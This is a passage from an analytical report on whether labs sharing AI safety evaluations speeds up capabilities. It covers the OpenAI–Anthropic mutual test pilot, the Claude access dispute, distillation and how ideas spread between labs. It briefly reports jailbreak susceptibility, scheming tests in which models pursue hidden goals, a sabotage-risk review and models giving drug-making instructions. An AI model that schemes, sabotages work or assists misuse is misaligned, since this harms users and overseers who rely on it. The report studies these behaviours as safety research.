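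The new tasks showed a large gap between how models perform on work that a computer can mark and on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models kept improving quickly at coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks.

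Models also seem to perform worse on real work inside the labs than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google about the tasks their own staff give to AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Training for tests could produce such a gap, but so could the unclear goals and missing information in ordinary work, even if no lab had aimed at METR's tasks.

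A shared test seems more likely to speed up capabilities by giving labs problems to train on than by being well known. A lab's managers can learn from a well-known score that they are behind, but engineers need problems with reliable automatic marking to close much of the gap.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from each other

In their 2025 pilot, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI ran all its tests through the same public API that paying customers use. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have blocked the test questions. OpenAI therefore saw answers that ordinary customers could not get, but only to the kinds of questions those safeguards were meant to stop.

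OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. This result may overstate Claude's performance, because OpenAI had devised these attacks against its own models. Claude was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make things up, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. In tests of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason before answering.

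Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust. The other three were more willing to help with misuse and gave, for example, detailed instructions for making drugs.

It is hard to credit the exercise with particular changes. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which hallucinated less, flattered users less and was harder to misuse, but it had launched the model about three weeks before the two companies published their results. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, so it would probably have worked on the same problems anyway. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models. The exercise may have influenced Petri, but Anthropic had other reasons to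 automate its tests.

Some of the findings had commercial value. OpenAI learned how Claude balanced wrong answers against refusals, which affects how useful customers find a model. It said that studying how both labs approached this problem was valuable. Its report also quotes long passages of Claude's reasoning, which show how the model recognises an attack. But any customer could have bought access to the same models and counted the refusals. Apart from the relaxed safeguards, the exercise added little to what the companies could already find out about each other.

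### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the results came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in "direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer Claude or use it to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements, as was standard in the industry.

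Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The comparisons covered coding and creative writing as well as responses to prompts about self-harm, defamation and child abuse material. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

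Both companies' accounts could be true. Comparing how two models respond to someone who mentions self-harm is safety work, while comparing how they write code shows a lab what it has to match. Both tests use the same access and may run in the same program, so Anthropic's exception depends on a purpose it cannot directly observe. Anthropic can see only the number and content of OpenAI's requests.

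OpenAI's engineers could also have gained something from Claude without testing it. If they used it to write software for training GPT-5, a rival's product was making their capability research more productive. Withdrawing access stopped that, which a rule about safety tests would not have done. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes it as intriguing that the companies published joint results in the same month as the dispute. The pilot's limits make this easier to understand, since each company could stop sharing whenever it thought the access helped its rival's products more than it helped safety.

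The two companies do not appear to have published a second mutual exercise in 2026, but labs kept testing each other's models on their own initiative. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of the tasks. This gave OpenAI some information about its rivals' training data that neither Anthropic nor Google had agreed to share.

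### How much each design reveals

Whenever one lab's questions are used to test another lab's model, either the model's owner runs the test and sees the questions, or the other lab runs it and sees the model's answers. The labs can choose how much more to share, and the table lists the main options.

| What one lab gives another | What the receiving lab learns | Value for training more capable models |
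|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Where the models stand | None directly, but a close score may encourage a race |
| Test questions | What the other lab considers important, with examples | Small: it can memorise the questions or write similar ones |
| Environments with automatic marking | Problems a model can attempt repeatedly for reward | Large if the tasks involve skills that customers want |
| A model's answers in bulk | How the other model responds, and perhaps how it reasons | Potentially large: its own model can imitate the answers |

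An environment built for safety can also be useful for capabilities with little change. Suppose Google builds 2,000 realistic programming jobs to test whether coding agents delete files they should leave alone, along with a program that checks the files afterwards. Another lab could use the same jobs to train its agent, rewarding it for finishing the work as well as for leaving the files intact. A test of whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent can't be reused this way.

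A large set of a model's answers can pass on its capabilities even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's audit allowed up to 15 turns of conversation on each of the 500 tasks, or as many as 7,500 answers from each model. The contractors who helped train InstructGPT wrote about 13,000 answers. A large safety test may therefore produce enough material to copy a model through its outputs, though most answers about refusals and jailbreaks would do little to improve a rival's model at programming. A contract could require the tester to delete the answers once it has scored them.

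Revealing less makes safety work harder, because a lab that learns only that its model failed 12 percent of a scheming test has little idea what to fix. The tester can solve most of this problem by returning the conversations in which the model failed. The lab then sees its own model's answers and a small part of the test, which is much less than a whole environment. It could train the model to pass those questions without fixing the fault, so the tester should keep the other questions secret and use them in the next round.

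After its audit, OpenAI advised putting passwords on published test material and filtering it out of training data. Both measures make a test less useful as training material and also more reliable as a measurement. Labs therefore have reason to keep questions private whether they want to limit the effect on capabilities or to get accurate safety scores.

### Testing by a third party

An outside organisation can hold both the questions and the answers, so that neither lab sees the other's. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of how likely its own models were to sabotage people's work or otherwise act against them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic got independent criticism without opening its models or its evidence to OpenAI or Google. The White House Accord's outside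 audits would likewise take place within one company at a time.

This arrangement gives up one advantage of testing by a rival, whose engineers train frontier models every day and may think of failures that an outsider would miss. Felstead argues that joint testing helps labs avoid such blind spots. The labs could keep some of this benefit by each giving the third party questions to use on everyone's models.

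Third parties are also short of staff. METR says it may take some time to measure a new model, or may skip it altogether. Tests become more expensive as models improve, because they need longer tasks and METR needs people to do those tasks too. Suppose METR pays three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 20 tasks. If each task takes an hour, this costs $6,000, but if each takes a 40-hour working week, it costs $240,000, before METR has tested any models. Labs could share that cost, but as with any pooled test, they could spend the savings on capability research.

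Even a careful third party may reveal something useful to a lab's competitors. In November 2026, METR released a heavily redacted study of Anthropic suggesting that AI might be doubling the company's rate of AI progress, Newsroom America reported. The redactions presumably kept Anthropic's methods from its rivals, but they also made the claim hard for anyone else to check. OpenAI and Google can still infer from the number alone that automating their own research could be worth a large investment.

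Shared evaluations should speed up capabilities most when labs exchange automatically graded tasks in skills that customers pay for, or large numbers of a model's answers, and could not have built or bought these otherwise.

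## How quickly ideas already pass between labs

How much time an agreement can save depends on how quickly frontier labs already learn from each other's papers, models and announcements, and from people who change jobs.

### How far apart the models are

Nobody has measured how long a typical idea takes to get from one lab to another. The nearest substitute is how long one group of models takes to match another group's scores. Most of these comparisons are between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through a service.

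*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's comparisons on narrower skills. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models carry out cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the ratings firm Artificial Analysis.

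| Date of estimate | Basis | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General index (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 on another general index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack tests (The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| September 2026 | Photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
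| October 2026 | Cyberattack index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The real gaps are probably longer, because these comparisons miss the stronger models that closed labs haven't released, and because developers can train on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders had the score that the followers have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current score. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. But the best closed model by then scored 157.7. If Kimi's developer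 improved as fast as OpenAI did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, it would need a little over six months to reach that score.

The leading closed labs are closer to each other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched it 23 days later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed it after 79 days, though the margins of error overlap.

OpenAI can't have studied Gemini 3 Pro, learned its methods and trained GPT-5.2 in 23 days. The two companies must have worked in parallel, perhaps with different methods. So a short gap between scores doesn't prove that ideas pass quickly, but it limits how much one lab could gain by copying the other.

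A few cases show how quickly a particular idea can spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came close to matching it in seven months. The team's system scored about 80 percent on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold's 90. Rivals had strong reasons to copy these famous successes, but a minor training trick that nobody announces could stay inside one lab for years.

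### Papers, and limits on publishing them

Publication used to give every lab the same method on the same day, as it did with RLHF. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has since toughened its internal reviews and placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. It credits the Financial Times with discovering this in April 2025. In Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), a DeepMind researcher doubts that the company would now publish the transformer, the design behind most language models.

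Companies also publish less about how they build particular models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores what developers disclosed about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of a possible 24. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google said that disclosing its compute and model designs could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its work.

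Some labs may hold back safety research too. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who say that some of this work stays unpublished or goes through long embargoes, though the evidence is limited and anecdotal. If a lab embargoes a safety paper for six months, a private exchange could give a rival the method up to six months before publication.

An embargo may also leak, because researchers who leave a lab take their unpublished knowledge with them. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind over a recent 12-month period went to Anthropic, and Fortune reports a suggestion that the publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive to researchers.

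### Training on a rival's answers

A lab can also benefit from a rival's model without learning how the rival built it, by training its own "student" model on the rival model's answers (distillation). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this lets a company with little computing power reuse one expensive query repeatedly.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

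How much distillation helps depends on the skill and on the size of the student model. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 94, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84. On hard science questions, the scores were 72, 62 and 34 percent, and guessing would have given about 25. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could help a lab as much as having several times the compute, across a broad range of skills. It thinks this probably wouldn't make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, partly because a lab still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

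On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

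SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies did not object to distillation in general, which labs commonly use on their own models. Chinese officials had also called distillation a standard technique when US officials raised the matter in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

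A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If Anthropic cut off one Chinese company on a known date while another kept its access, researchers could help settle this by comparing how much each company's next models improved on private tests. If the company without access kept pace, distillation was probably not the main reason.

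Distillation can also be very fast. According to the advisory, MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But the method works only on models that outsiders can use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant gave the risk of distillation as a reason for keeping them internal. If labs do keep them internal, rivals will be able to distill only the models that labs choose to sell, and the gap between the labs and their rivals may grow.

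### Learning that something is possible

A lab can gain just from hearing that a rival has succeeded. Suppose a project costs $5 million and would be worth $20 million if it worked. A lab that gives it a 10 percent chance expects a return of $2 million, so it doesn't start the project. If news of a rival's success raises the estimate to 60 percent, the expected return is $12 million and the project is worth starting. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners matched that time once someone had shown it was possible.

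A dispute over a mathematical result in September 2026 may be an example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous problem asks whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, about 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several closely related problems.

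OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. They had a powerful new model in training and set it to work on all the problems that were still open. Some groups of AI agents tried to prove that fluids always flow smoothly, and others tried to disprove it. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so OpenAI moved more agents to the Navier–Stokes problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

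OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from his work with Alpöge. The two had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Buckmaster raised concerns that their private material might have contributed to OpenAI's proof, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, an approach that Buckmaster said almost nobody else he knew was taking. He said that he had not seen the proof, did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing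 anyone.

Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to deprive him of credit but apologised for one remark.

According to OpenAI, a rumour with no technical content was enough to start a project that cost millions of dollars. Sam Altman said, "We were curious if ours could do it too." If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the choice of approach leaked as well. Some of that approach was already public. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

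The rumour may have saved OpenAI little time, because the company might soon have tried its new model on famous problems anyway. A proof is also easier to copy this way than a training method. A computer checked OpenAI's proof in less than a day, whereas a lab may need months of experiments to learn whether a new training method works in a large model. But the case shows that one lab can set a competitor's research agenda without either sharing any methods. A safety report could do the same just by mentioning a new capability.

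### What five months are worth

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that the same performance takes a third of the compute. An idea that improves efficiency by 10 percent is then worth ln 1.1 / ln 3 = 0.087 years, or about one month of progress.

Suppose a lab would have picked up this idea from a rival after six months, but gets it after one through an agreement. For the next five months, the lab is one month ahead of where it would have been. The advantage then disappears, because the lab would have had the idea by that point anyway, and the long-run rate of progress is unchanged.

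With a steady flow of ideas, the advantage lasts as long as the agreement does. Twelve such ideas a year roughly triple efficiency. Suppose two equal labs find six each, with no overlap, and each gets the other's ideas six months late. Each lab is then always missing three of its rival's ideas. If an agreement cuts the delay to one month, each is missing only half an idea, which puts both about 2.6 months ahead of where they would have been. The gain stays at 2.6 months because efficiency still triples every year, as it did before the agreement.

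A safety agreement would cover only some of these ideas. If one of each lab's six ideas comes from safety research, sharing it sooner puts the labs about 13 days ahead. The gain would be smaller if the labs often found the same things independently.

The yearly tripling is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims of steady exponential gains in training efficiency and argues that many improvements are adjustments to particular hardware or a particular size of model. A rival with different chips would gain less from these adjustments. But if efficiency only doubled each year, an idea that raises it by 10 percent would equal 1.7 months of progress instead of one.

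An agreement would change the long-run rate only if it changed the number or size of the ideas that labs find each year. It could raise the rate if labs told each other about failed experiments and used the time they saved to test something new. One extra idea a year would add about a month of progress every year, and after two and a half years the total would match the 2.6 months gained from faster sharing. Joint research could also produce ideas that neither lab would have had alone, and early access to one idea could lead to others. The rate could fall if labs did less research because rivals would get the results so soon.

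### Whether ideas or compute set the pace

Faster sharing matters less if labs already have more ideas than they can test. Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months.

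Spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At those rates, Anthropic's spending rises by 10 percent in 25 days and OpenAI's in 32. If the price of compute stayed constant, each company would gain as much from about a month's growth in spending as from an idea equivalent to 10 percent more compute.

Some ideas improve efficiency by far more than 10 percent. Reasoning models improved it much more than most innovations did, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, although Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. But R1 is poor evidence of what ideas alone can achieve, because the US agencies say distillation helped DeepSeek train it.

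Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so hearing about a rival's failed experiments saves compute as well as researchers' time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that what they learn from others doesn't replace most of this work. When compute is scarce, news of failed experiments may be the most valuable information labs share in a safety collaboration.

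### Automated research

If AI models do more of the research, labs may find and absorb ideas faster. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt. DeepMind attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

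Both reports could be right, because Anthropic estimated who leads the work and DeepMind measured how fast its models improve. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before, research goes only 35 percent faster. AI help with the remaining work would increase that figure, while a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce it.

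Other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, but more code in one project does not necessarily mean faster progress in AI. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the effect had grown quickly or he was counting something different.

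Automated research should at least shorten the time between hearing about an idea and using it. Suppose a lab needs one month to write the code for a rival's method, two months to test it and three to train a model with it. If agents wrote the code in a week and halved the testing time, the total would fall from six months to about four and a quarter. The training run would still take three months, and most of the testing would need chips.

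If the same agents can work out a rival's method from a rumour or a short announcement, labs have less need for an agreement. An agreement becomes more valuable when the method is too obscure to guess and a lab can put it to use within weeks with the agents' help. In either case, the labs with the most compute benefit most, because they can run more agents and test more of what the agents suggest. If those labs also keep their best research models internal, a company outside the frontier could receive a safety paper on the same day they do and take months longer to use it.

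Sharing safety research speeds up capabilities most when it reveals useful ideas or failures that would otherwise have stayed secret for a long time, and when the labs receiving it have enough compute to use it at once.
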